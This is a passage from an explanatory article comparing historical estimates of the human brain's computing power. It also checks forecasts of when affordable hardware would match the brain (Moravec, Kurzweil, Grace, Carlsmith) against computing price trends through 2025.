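In 2015, several years before Beniaguev's experiment, the machine learning researcher Tim Dettmers estimated 1.075 × 10^21 FLOPS for the brain, similar to the figure in the last row of the table. This is about 100,000 times Kurzweil's number, and Dettmers considered it a lower bound.

Dettmers thought Kurzweil was relying on outdated neuroscience. He wrote that researchers did not have the data to show that spikes in dendrites matter for information processing until 2013. He compared the effect of such a spike to a step in convolutional networks, the type of neural network then used to recognise images, that keeps the strongest signal in a neighbourhood. He concluded that a single neuron resembles an entire convolutional network. On that view, each neuron repeatedly applies a large grid of weights to inputs spread across its branches and over time, which takes much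 more computation than one operation per spike.

Most of his total comes from the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. It contains some 50 billion very small neurons that send signals to about 100 million very large ones, the Purkinje cells, each with around 100,000 synapses. Dettmers wrote that "almost all computation is carried out by the cerebellum". He left out gene regulation, glia, electrical synapses and learning because they were too complicated or there was too little evidence to model them.

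His emphasis on dendrites has held up better than his emphasis on the cerebellum. Carlsmith notes that the cerebellum has only about a tenth of the brain's mass and uses less than a tenth of its energy. A few people are born without one, and some reports describe their intelligence as only mildly affected, though others dispute this. Such mild effects would be surprising if the cerebellum did nearly all of the brain's computing.

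Dettmers's total works out to about 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, close to what Beniaguev's network needs. This agreement is limited confirmation, because both figures come from treating a neuron as a convolutional network, and it is disputed whether reproducing what a neuron does requires one.

### Scaling up from the eye

Another way to estimate the brain's computing power is to take a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, measure how much computing power the computer uses, and scale that up to the size of the whole brain. This method doesn't require knowing what happens inside neurons.

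Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one reports on a small patch of the image, mostly whether there is an edge or movement in it. Moravec, a roboticist, knew from his own field that a program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement. The retina seems to process about ten images per second, so:

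1 million fibres × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain has a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimetres, which Moravec took to be 100,000 times that of the retina. Multiplying his estimate of 1,000 MIPS for the retina by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, for the whole brain.

Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997. The machine's special chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and concluded that the match was consistent with his estimate. But he had no separate evidence for that fraction. If his figure for the brain had been ten times higher, a three-hundredth would have seemed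 about as plausible.

Moravec's estimate allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he conceded was probably too few to simulate one. He assumed that efficient programs would reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, without imitating the individual cells, so his total is much lower than estimates from brain simulations.

The retina also does more than Moravec allowed for. It adapts to light levels that vary by a factor of about a billion over a day, compensates for its own delay by anticipating where a moving object will be, and signals when an expected flash fails to appear. More recent models cover more of this behaviour because researchers train neural networks to predict the spikes in the optic nerve. Carlsmith looked at two such networks. One, which Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained on salamander retinas, needs about 10^7 FLOP/s per optic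 nerve fibre if many fibres share its early layers. The other, which Batty and colleagues trained on primate retinas, needs about 10^8, compared with Moravec's figure of 1,000. For a million fibres, the networks imply 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, as much as Moravec's estimate for the whole brain.

The multiplier for scaling up from the retina to the brain depends on what one counts. The brain has about 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. The ratio of volumes is also uncertain, since Sarpeshkar's figure of 0.4 cubic centimetres for the retina would reduce Moravec's factor of 100,000 to about 4,000. Across the whole range of multipliers, the estimate for the brain is 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s based on the neural networks and 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP/s based on Moravec's method.

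Carlsmith considers the higher range only weak evidence that his own is too low. The researchers were trying to predict spikes accurately rather than with as little computation as possible, and nobody has established how small such a network could be. He compares the salamander network with EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Both need around 10^10 FLOP/s. The salamander network uses this to predict the output of 2,500 cells responding to a tiny black-and-white image, while EfficientNet-B2 uses it to classify ten larger colour photographs per second. Recognising objects must include a good part of what the retina does, such as finding edges, so the retina models probably use more computation than they need.

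In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, the shorter summary of his work, Carlsmith (2020) makes another estimate by comparing EfficientNet-B2 with the visual cortex, which holds roughly 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons. The estimate assumes that 1 percent of the visual cortex's capacity goes into the kind of classification the program does, and that the program would need 100 times more computation, or 10^12 FLOP/s, to do it as well as a person. That share of the visual cortex is between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the brain, so the whole brain comes to 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Other guesses for the two unknowns give anything from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. Carlsmith calls the guesses "very made-up", and the visual cortex certainly does much more than classify images; in mice, for example, its activity reflects how the animal is moving.

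### What the energy budget allows

Physics limits how much computing any machine can do on a given power supply, at least if it works like an ordinary computer. Landauer's principle states that erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

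Ordinary computers erase bits whenever they do arithmetic. If each FLOP erased only one bit, an ideal computer using as much power as the brain could perform 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith puts the limit at about 10^21 FLOP/s for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, and about 10^19 FLOP/s if the computer multiplies as present-day chips do, erasing hundreds of bits each time.

This doesn't by itself rule out the highest estimates, because brains don't perform FLOP. A computer can need a lot of arithmetic to imitate a physical process that takes the brain little energy, just as it takes a lot of arithmetic to calculate the shape a soap film settles into. In theory it is also possible to compute while erasing hardly any bits. The limit therefore applies only if a computer needs no more than about one FLOP to reproduce whatever the brain does when it erases a bit. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted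 were confident that it needs far less than that, though not all of them agreed.

Their better argument is that living tissue is far from the physical limit of energy efficiency. Carlsmith's full report cites a 1998 estimate by Simon Laughlin and colleagues that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum. If the whole brain were that inefficient, it would have enough energy for only about 10^14 to 10^17 elementary operations per second, close to the range from counting spikes. This is very rough, but it makes it hard to accept Dettmers's 10^21 as the number of operations the brain physically performs each second, though simulating a brain could still take that many.

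### Measuring communication instead

In 2015 the research group AI Impacts proposed measuring the brain in traversed edges per second (TEPS) instead of counting operations, in *Brain performance in TEPS*. TEPS comes from a benchmark for supercomputers. The machine builds a large random network of points and links, then searches outward from a starting point until it has reached every point it can. The score is the number of links it follows per second. This mostly tests how quickly the machine can move information between its parts, which is often what slows down large computers.

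The brain can't run the benchmark, but it is already a network. Its neurons are the points and its synapses are the links, so every spike that passes through a synapse counts as following one link:

1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

The best supercomputer on the benchmark at the time, Sequoia, managed 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, which is just inside the range for the brain.

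An advantage of this measure is that one can count spikes arriving at synapses without knowing what they are for. Estimating the brain's FLOP/s requires deciding what counts as an operation in a system nobody fully understands. Communication also appears to be a large part of what the brain does. AI Impacts estimated that at least a tenth of the brain's energy goes on sending signals, and argued that evolution would have spent that energy elsewhere if communication were not valuable.

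The estimate assumes that a spike carries about as much information as one step of the benchmark. It also leaves out communication within neurons, which would matter a lot if dendrites are as active as Dettmers thought. A neuron also has several thousand connections, while a point in the benchmark's network has about 32. AI Impacts expected this difference to matter little, because the time the benchmark's search takes depends mainly on the total number of links.

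The TEPS estimate multiplies the same two numbers as the method of counting signals, the number of synapses and the firing rate, although AI Impacts presented it as relatively independent of earlier estimates. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, acknowledged that nobody had found out how often synapses convey spikes, so the calculation uses the firing rate of neurons instead. An error in either number would affect both methods equally, but the TEPS method doesn't require a guess about how many FLOP each spike is equivalent to.

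Converting the result to FLOP/s requires that guess again. AI Impacts found that eight leading supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every TEPS, which would give the brain 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But that ratio reflects how engineers build supercomputers, and there is no particular reason to expect the same ratio in the brain. Paul Christiano, another adviser to Open Philanthropy, compared the brain's communication with that of a single Nvidia V100 graphics chip and thought the chip was at least as good. The V100 performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, which would suggest that the brain needs no more than that. The two results differ by a factor of 100 to 3,000.

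### Simulating the brain at different levels of detail

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, published a study of whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a particular brain into software. They estimated the computing power needed for increasingly detailed simulations. A network of spiking neurons would need about 10^18 FLOP/s. Adding the electrical behaviour of each neuron's separate parts would raise this to 10^22, and adding chemical concentrations inside the cells would raise it to 10^25. Tracking individual molecules would take 10^43.

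They also held an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, where most participants seemed to think that the right level was between spiking neurons and cell chemistry, or 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP per second. The participants were not a representative sample of neuroscientists, though. Carlsmith also noticed that the lowest figure, 10^18, doesn't follow from the method used for the rest of the list, which would give 10^19 (10^15 synapses × 10 FLOP for each × 1,000 time steps per second).

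These numbers are so much higher than Moravec's because a simulation has to imitate the brain's parts, while his efficient programs only have to match its results. The difference can be enormous, as it is for ordinary computers. The V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock speed of about 10^9 cycles per second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that it performs 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times its real capacity of 10^14. Hertling's figures from brain simulations, which made the brain look more than a million times as powerful as Urban's did, may be inflated in the same way.

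The brain might also be harder to simplify than a chip. Engineers design transistors so that we can ignore everything about them except whether they are on or off. No evolutionary pressure kept the brain's computation separate from its chemistry in this way, so the brain may use some of the chemistry that simple models leave out.

### Why the range stays so wide

Some basic numbers about the brain are still uncertain. Textbooks long stated that it has ten glia for every neuron, until better counting methods showed that the ratio is about one to one. Estimates of the number of synapses still differ by a factor of ten. But estimates of the brain's computing differ by many orders of magnitude, and better counts would narrow that range by one or two at most.

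Most of the disagreement is about which details matter, and neuroscientists can't yet do the experiments that would settle it. They can't record from all of a neuron's synapses at once or stimulate them in patterns of their choosing, so they don't know exactly how any neuron turns its inputs into spikes. They also don't know what most circuits are for, so they can't tell whether a simplified model has left out something important.

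More data might not be enough. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods from neuroscience to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s, in which they could observe and alter every transistor. The methods found interesting patterns but didn't reveal how the chip processes information. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Computing power was not the obstacle. A working simulation would be very useful because researchers could remove one detail after another and see when the simulated worm stopped behaving normally.

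Experts start from different assumptions. Some begin with a simple model that has had some success and want evidence before adding to it, while others begin with the full complexity of the cell and want evidence before leaving anything out. There is little evidence of either kind, so they end up close to where they started. Several told Carlsmith that views on the question, sometimes including their own, come partly from gut feeling or how people were trained.

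Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He is not a neuroscientist, and he suspected that the experts who agreed to talk to him leaned towards low figures. Still, the middle of his range has the most support. The estimates above 10^18 mostly come from simulating the brain's parts, and nobody has shown that a machine needs to do that to match the brain. The low estimates may fall short, because they come from programs that do only a fraction of what the corresponding part of the brain does.

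| Source | Method | Estimate for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10^14 instructions per second (100 million MIPS) |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Synapses × maximum rate | 10^16 calculations per second |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Simulation of spiking neurons | 10^18 FLOP/s |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Simulation with detailed electrical behaviour | 10^22 FLOP/s |
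| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Simulation with cell chemistry | 10^25 FLOP/s |
| AI Impacts, 2015 | Communication | 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS |
| Dettmers, 2015 | Neurons as convolutional networks | 10^21 FLOP/s |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Synapses × average firing rate × FLOP per spike | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Neural-network models of the retina, scaled up | 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s |
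| Carlsmith, 2020 | Image classifier compared with the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Landauer's principle and 20 watts | At most 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, if the brain works like a computer |

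## How is a date for matching the brain calculated, and did the dates hold?

The calculation needs an estimate of the brain's speed, today's price of computing, the rate at which that price falls, and the price at which someone would buy. If B is the brain's speed in FLOP/s, c is today's price of one FLOP/s, P is the affordable price and D is the number of years in which computing gets ten times cheaper, the wait in years is

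t = D × log10(B × c / P)

B × c is what a computer as fast as the brain would cost today, and the logarithm counts the tenfold price cuts that separate this from P. (D is about 3.3 times the doubling time.)

The calculation is often just a matter of adding exponents. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, multiplied 10^11 neurons by up to 10^4 connections each and up to 100 firings per second. It reduced the result from 10^17 to 10^16 because the brain doesn't always run at full capacity. A top personal computer was then five orders of magnitude short of that figure. The institute took Moore's law to mean a gain of 2.5 orders of magnitude per decade at the same price, so the gap would close in 20 years, in the late 2020s. That rate amounts to a doubling every 14 months, which is much faster than Moore's own rate.

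Other forecasters arrived at similar dates from different estimates of the brain's computing power. Colin Harrison, a director at IBM, said in Gulf News' *Computing power to equal human brain by 2025* that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a brain by 2025. Harrison rated the chess computer Deep Blue as equal to a lizard, whereas Moravec had rated it at a thirtieth of a human. If computing gets ten times cheaper every three or four years, even a large disagreement about the brain's computing power moves the date by only a few years.

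### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

Moravec put the brain at 100 million MIPS. He graphed how many MIPS $1,000 bought in 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. That number doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and, it seemed, every year by the late 1990s. Taking $1,000 as an affordable price, he expected computers suitable for humanlike robots in the 2020s. Grace (2015) extended his graph and read off about 2.3 million MIPS per $1,000 for 2015. Moravec's figure for the brain is 43 times higher, or about five and a half doublings, so at one doubling a year $1,000 would buy that much computing in 2020.

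Setting the price at $1,000 made the predicted date more than a decade later. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's figure, and he expected their successors to pass it within ten years. But such machines cost tens of millions of dollars, and he saw no reason to "tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar asset to develop one ersatz-human" when real humans were plentiful.

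By 2009 he was less confident about the growth rate. Grace quotes him as writing that cost reductions had "abated" since 1990, that a home computer had reached about 10,000 MIPS, and that closing the gap with the human brain would take another 20 or 30 years. That moves the date to between 2029 and 2039, and implies a doubling every 18 to 27 months instead of every 12. In a passage that the Foresight Institute reproduced, he compared a 2008 personal computer to a guppy's brain.

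Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, used the same affordable price and a brain of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, which he later rounded to 10^16. His graph of 49 machines showed speed per dollar doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He concluded that the growth rate was itself growing exponentially, and fitted this formula:

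calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The exponent contains another exponential, so the doubling time shrinks from about 14 months in 2000 to 11 months in 2023. On this curve, $1,000 buys computing equal to a human brain's around 2023, and one cent buys the same amount around 2037.

For his curve, Kurzweil assumed that from 2000 onwards most computing would consist of neural-network calculations, which special hardware could do at least 100 times more cheaply than an ordinary processor. He equated that factor with about six years of progress, so without it the formula gives 2029 instead of 2023.

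Kurzweil gave more than one date. In the same essay, he also predicted that personal computers would match the brain by around 2020, and he repeated that year in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008). He gave separate dates for AI because he considered the hardware "necessary but not sufficient". According to AI Impacts' summary of his 2005 book, he expected a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge couldn't tell it from a person in conversation, and the Singularity to follow in 2045. By then, Kurzweil calculated, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second, and the computers built in one year would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. AI Impacts could not see why a billion was the right multiple.

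### The price of a brain by the hour

In April 2015 Grace calculated what a brain's worth of computing would cost per hour, which can be compared with wages. AI Impacts had just estimated that one FLOP/s cost about $10^-13 per hour, and that the price was falling tenfold roughly every four years.

Moravec's figure first had to be converted from MIPS. Sandberg and Bostrom had compared the two measures across many computers and found that, on average,

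millions of FLOP/s = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89

so 100 million MIPS corresponds to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and

3 × 10^13 FLOP/s × $10^-13 = $3 per hour

The same multiplication gives $1,000 an hour for Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16. The three levels of simulation that Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop favoured cost far more. A simulation of spiking neurons, at 10^18 FLOP/s, costs $100,000 an hour. Adding detailed electrical behaviour (10^22) raises this to $1 billion, and adding cell chemistry (10^25) to $1 trillion.

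Grace then asked when each machine could compete with a person who costs $100 an hour. A price of $100,000 needs three tenfold cuts to reach $100, which take 12 years and give a date of 2027. The two more detailed simulations need seven and ten cuts, which give 2043 and 2055. Kurzweil's figure needs one cut, which gives 2019, and Moravec's had already dropped below $100 in about 2009. The prices differ by a factor of more than 100 billion, but the dates span only 46 years. That range is still too wide to be much use for planning, and Grace described the result as a "half-century long haze".

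A follow-up, AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015), gave a similar range, from $2 an hour to $700 billion an hour. It also estimated the cost of hardware that could move as much information as the brain, measured by the TEPS benchmark, at $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. Storage to match the brain's memory cost only $300 to $3,000 to buy, so memory was not the obstacle.

### How fast computing got cheaper

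In 2015, good evidence supported a tenfold fall in the cost of computing every four years. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares several long-run studies. The economist William Nordhaus found that computing per dollar had grown 55 percent a year since 1940, though the rate ranged from under 30 percent in the 1960s and 1970s to about 80 percent after 1980. Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber found growth of 77 percent a year from 2000 to 2014. Sandberg and Bostrom's longer series for FLOP/s rose more slowly, by a factor of ten every 7.7 years. Two of these studies draw heavily on data that Moravec collected, so they are less independent than they look.

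When AI Impacts checked recent prices in 2017, the trend looked much slower. Graphics chips were the cheapest source of computing, and between about 2011 and 2017 their speed per dollar grew at a rate of tenfold every 10 to 16 years. Based on a separate set of benchmark scores, tenfold growth took 12 years.

Short-term trends are hard to measure, though. Sellers charge different prices for the same chip, manufacturers quote theoretical speeds, and benchmarks change. According to AI Impacts' *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow*, an error of one order of magnitude hardly matters over 75 years but can hide everything that happened in the last five. The researchers kept getting results they couldn't believe and searching for the mistake. They warned that the errors they had missed probably made the results look plausible.

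Measurements since then also have to account for changes in how chips store numbers. Computers commonly store each number in 64, 32, 16 or 8 bits. Shorter numbers are less exact, but a chip can multiply more of them per second. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, explains that AI developers have moved to shorter formats because neural networks tolerate small errors well. Chipmakers followed them. In an early sign of this change, AI Impacts found no progress in 64-bit speed per dollar over five years, apparently because manufacturers were giving it up for 32-bit speed.

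To compare chips that use different number formats, Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number. By this measure, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second at the start of 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025, after adjusting for inflation. The fitted growth rate is 49 percent a year, which means doubling every 1.7 years and a tenfold gain every 5.8. Speed per dollar grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But a comparison over a longer period gives a rate close to the fitted one, as Blackwell's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100, which Nvidia launched in 2016.

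| Measurement | Period | Years for a tenfold gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | 1940–2001 | about 5 |
| Nordhaus | 1980–2001 | about 4 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, FLOP/s | since the 1940s | 7.7 |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber, MIPS | 2000–2014 | about 4 |
| AI Impacts, graphics chips | about 2011–2017 | 10 to 16 |
| Epoch AI, AI chips, adjusted for number format | 2023–2025 | 5.8 |

None of the recent measurements shows the acceleration that Kurzweil's formula requires. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* compares an ordinary exponential with an accelerating one from 2023 onwards. Computing becomes about ten times cheaper by 2030 on the ordinary curve, and about a thousand times cheaper on the accelerating one. The accelerating curve required price-performance to improve about 15-fold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's figures show a 2.5-fold gain, almost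 exactly what the ordinary exponential predicts.

### Grace's dates with newer prices

With Grace's 2015 prices and the slower trend that AI Impacts found in 2017, the simulation of spiking neurons would reach $100 an hour between 2045 and 2063 instead of in 2027. The most detailed simulation would not reach that price until the 22nd century.

This overstates the delay, because Grace's starting price was too high. It works out to about $3 per billion FLOP/s, which AI Impacts later found to be the price of computing on a top supercomputer. Graphics chips were much cheaper. It is better to start from recent chip prices. Dividing Epoch AI's 1.4 × 10^12 by 16 gives about 9 × 10^10 16-bit operations per second per dollar. If a chip lasts three years, as AI Impacts assumes, one FLOP/s costs about $4 × 10^-16 per hour, 230 times less than in Grace's calculation. The last column of the table starts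 from this price and assumes Epoch AI's growth rate continues.

| Brain estimate | Price per hour in 2015 | Year it reaches $100 an hour: Grace | With a tenfold fall every 10 to 16 years | From late-2025 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s (Moravec) | $3 | 2009 | already passed | already passed |
| 10^16 (Kurzweil) | $1,000 | 2019 | 2025–2031 | already passed |
| 10^18 (spiking neurons) | $100,000 | 2027 | 2045–2063 | 2029 |
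| 10^22 (electrical detail) | $1 billion | 2043 | 2085–2127 | 2052 |
| 10^25 (cell chemistry) | $1 trillion | 2055 | 2115–2175 | 2070 |

Grace's date of 2027 now looks about two years too early. The high starting price and the overly fast decline largely cancelled out, and shorter number formats made up some of the difference. The later dates are delayed more because the slower rate has more time to take effect. The new prices cover only the chip, not its server, electricity or network, and they assume that it always runs at its theoretical peak. If the true cost is three times as high, each of the future dates will be a little under three years later.

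AI Impacts redid the calculation in *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), using ranges instead of single numbers. For the brain it used 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, from the TEPS method. At $100 an hour, three years cost $2.6 million, so hardware matches a person once it delivers between 4 × 10^9 and 1.3 × 10^11 FLOP/s per dollar. Cheap hardware in 2017 delivered between 3 × 10^8 and 3 × 10^10, and that figure was growing by between 16 and 78 percent a year. Combining the extremes gives a date between 2003 and 2058. The earliest date uses the slowest growth because, if hardware has already passed the brain, slower growth means it did so longer ago. After allowing for a wider range of brain estimates, AI Impacts gave a 30 percent chance that hardware parity had already happened, 45 percent that it would happen by 2040 and 25 percent that it would take longer.

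By late 2025 the average AI chip delivered 9 × 10^10 operations per second per dollar at 16 bits, near the top of the range that AI Impacts required, and about 1.8 × 10^11 at 8 bits, above the whole range. If the TEPS estimates are roughly right, computing as fast as the brain now costs less than paying a worker $100 an hour.

### A thousand dollars or a million

Moravec, Kurzweil and Urban based their dates on a $1,000 computer. Grace expected someone to build an AI by the time the hardware cost about $1 million, if not sooner. A machine that lasts three years and replaces a worker who earns about $50 an hour is worth roughly that much, since it can work around the clock. Even if it worked only 40 hours a week, a $1,000 machine would cost 16 cents an hour, several hundred times less than the worker's wage, so employers would buy one before the price fell that far.

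The two prices, $1,000 and $1 million, differ by a factor of 1,000. If the price of computing falls tenfold every four years, choosing $1 million makes the date 12 years earlier. The difference is 17 years at Epoch AI's rate and 30 to 48 years at the slow rate from 2017. By Urban's figures, $1,000 bought 10^13 calculations per second in 2015, so $1 million bought 10^16. Had he used Grace's threshold, he would have dated hardware parity to 2015, the year he was writing.

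Even with the price fixed at $1 million, the date depends heavily on which price trend is used. Sandberg and Bostrom, whose dates Grace reproduces, calculated that $1 million would buy a simulation of spiking neurons in 2019 if prices followed the trend for supercomputers, and in 2042 if they followed the trend for retail computers. The 2019 date was too early. At the end of 2025, $1 million bought chips capable of about 9 × 10^16 operations per second at 16 bits, less than a tenth of the 10^18 required. At Epoch AI's rate, $1 million will be enough in about 2032, ten years before 2042.

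Moravec's reason for choosing $1,000 also turned out to be wrong, because companies have been willing to spend far more than $20 million on AI hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Each H100 performs about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, for a total of about 1.5 × 10^21. That is more than Dettmers's estimate for the brain, and 150,000 times Kurzweil's.

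### What $1,000 buys now

Urban's forecast that $1,000 would buy a computer matching the brain by 2025 relied on a thousandfold gain in ten years, while Moore's law gives 32-fold. Of the price records that AI Impacts collected, only a list on Wikipedia showed gains that fast. Its prices fell tenfold about every three years after 1997, or more than a thousandfold in a decade, but AI Impacts found the list "dubious" and poorly sourced. The next fastest record, Sandberg and Bostrom's most recent figures for MIPS, grew tenfold every 3.5 years, or about 720-fold in a decade. Urban's starting point of 10^13 operations per second for $1,000 was reasonable, as it is within the range that AI Impacts gave for cheap hardware in 2017.

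| Hardware | Number format | Operations per second per $1,000 | Shortfall from 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 at its 2025 price | 32-bit | 2.6 × 10^12 | 3,900-fold |
| Consumer graphics card, 2023 | 32-bit | 8 × 10^13 | 125-fold |
| Average AI chip, late 2025 | 16-bit | 9 × 10^13 | 110-fold |
| Average AI chip, late 2025 | 8-bit | 1.8 × 10^14 | 57-fold |
| Google TPU v6e | 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^14 | 22-fold |

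The H200's speed comes from Epoch AI's hardware data, and its price and the figures for AI chips come from Epoch AI's price series. The consumer card, which cost $270, is an example from *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*. All of these are peak speeds for the chip or card alone, and a buyer who needed only a twenty-sixth of an H200 would still have to pay for a whole one. The TPU, Google's own AI chip, looks especially cheap because Epoch AI uses what Google pays to have it made.

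The forecast fails on every row. Measured at 32 bits, $1,000 bought about eight times as much computing in 2023 as in Urban's figure for 2015. That is a doubling every 2.7 years, slower than Moore's law. Another year of 49 percent growth would bring the average AI chip to about 2.6 × 10^14 8-bit operations per second per $1,000 at the end of 2026, still only 1/38 of the 10^16 needed. If growth continues at that rate, $1,000 will buy 10^16 operations per second in about 2036 at 8 bits, or 2037 at 16.

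The size of the miss depends heavily on the number format. An H200 does about 15 times as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers as on 32-bit ones, and about 30 times as many on 8-bit ones, because it has special circuits for the short multiplications that neural networks use. Kurzweil was right to expect special hardware to make these calculations much cheaper, though his factor of 100 was too high for this chip. Estimates of the brain's speed rarely specify a format. Moravec guessed that a synapse stores about one byte, or 8 bits, which would make 8-bit arithmetic a fair match for Kurzweil's count of signals at synapses. Equations that track the voltages inside a neuron may need longer numbers, because small rounding errors can build up over many steps.

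Kurzweil's own dates of 2020 and 2023 have also passed. *Halfway to the Singularity (2025)* checks them against the price data in his 2024 book, which ends with a Google chip from 2023, and finds that $1,000 bought about a hundredth of the 10^16 calculations per second he had predicted for that year. This fits the rest of his record. Volunteers from the web forum LessWrong judged 42 percent of his 1999 predictions for 2009 to be true, and only 24 percent of those for 2019. Many of the predictions that had failed in 2009 came true over the next decade, so he was often right about the direction but too early with the date. His 2045 date for the Singularity requires $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second, which would happen in about 2095 at Epoch AI's rate.

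Wadhwa's forecast for smartphones missed by more. Apple rated the AI circuits in the iPhone 14 Pro, released in September 2022, at nearly 17 trillion operations per second. That is about 1/600 of 10^16, even though it counts low-precision operations. The phone's graphics processor performed roughly 2 trillion 32-bit operations per second, about 1/5,000 of 10^16.

Moravec's forecast was much more accurate. His 100 million MIPS converts to 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and by 2023 a $270 graphics card offered more than twice that per $1,000 with 32-bit numbers. If one operation counts as one instruction, the target is 10^14 per second. In late 2025, the average AI chip fell just short of that per $1,000 at 16 bits but exceeded it at 8 bits. By either conversion, $1,000 could buy his brain equivalent in the 2020s, as he had predicted in 1998. He was wrong about the yearly doubling, but his target was a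 hundred times lower than Kurzweil's, so slower progress was enough to reach it. Carlsmith's target is higher, at 10^15. The average chip offered about a sixth of that per $1,000 at 8 bits, and at Epoch AI's rate it would reach the target in about 2030.

Moravec's hardware forecast was met, but the humanlike robots he expected did not come with it. In 2015, people could rent as much computing power as he estimated the brain has for $3 an hour, without waiting for a $1,000 computer to match it. Grace noted that if his estimate was right and hardware mattered much more than software, "we would already be in the robot revolution". No human-level AI existed at any price that year, so either the brain does more computing than Moravec thought or human-level AI requires something besides a fast enough computer.

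## What would a computer as fast as the brain still lack?

A computer that performs as many operations per second as a brain can do nothing until it has a program to run. In modern AI, the program is a trained model. Training it takes a lot of data and far more computation than running it. The computer also needs enough memory to hold the model and connections fast enough to keep its processors supplied with data. How much it needs of each depends on the task, which the phrase "equivalent to the brain" does not specify.

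### What "equivalent" could mean

Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge over a river that already has one bridge. If the old bridge is made of 100,000 bricks, an engineer can be confident that 100,000 are enough. A cleverer design might need far fewer, but the engineer can't tell from the count how few. If the old bridge is steel, the engineer can still work out how many bricks would do the same job, but can't say how many are "equivalent" to the steel bridge without first deciding which of its properties matter.

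The brain doesn't perform floating-point operations (FLOP), so its "equivalent" in FLOP/s can mean three different things. It can mean a speed that is enough to do everything a brain does, given the right software, which Carlsmith estimated at 10^15 FLOP/s. It can also mean the lowest speed that would be enough, or the speed needed to copy the brain's own workings. The figures from brain simulations, 10^18 FLOP/s and up, are estimates for copying. Moravec and Kurzweil seem to have had in mind a machine that does what a brain does by any method, though Carlsmith finds neither entirely clear about this.

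The earliest possible date for human-level AI depends on the lowest computing speed that would be enough, which none of the brain estimates measures. For some tasks that speed is tiny. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies faster than any person. But Christiano told Carlsmith that he expected the brain to be close to maximally efficient at some other tasks, and to use most of its resources on them. If he is right, a machine that can do everything a person can won't need much less computing power than a brain. Carlsmith didn't investigate this claim.

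The computing power needed also depends on which programs engineers can find. An ideal program might need only 10^13 FLOP/s, but engineers would still need 10^16 FLOP/s if every known way of searching for it led to programs that slow.

### The missing software

Zuckerberg argued in 2016 that no amount of computing would produce human-level AI until somebody figured out how general learning without labels works. Moravec, by contrast, once wrote that "computer power is the pacing factor for AI".

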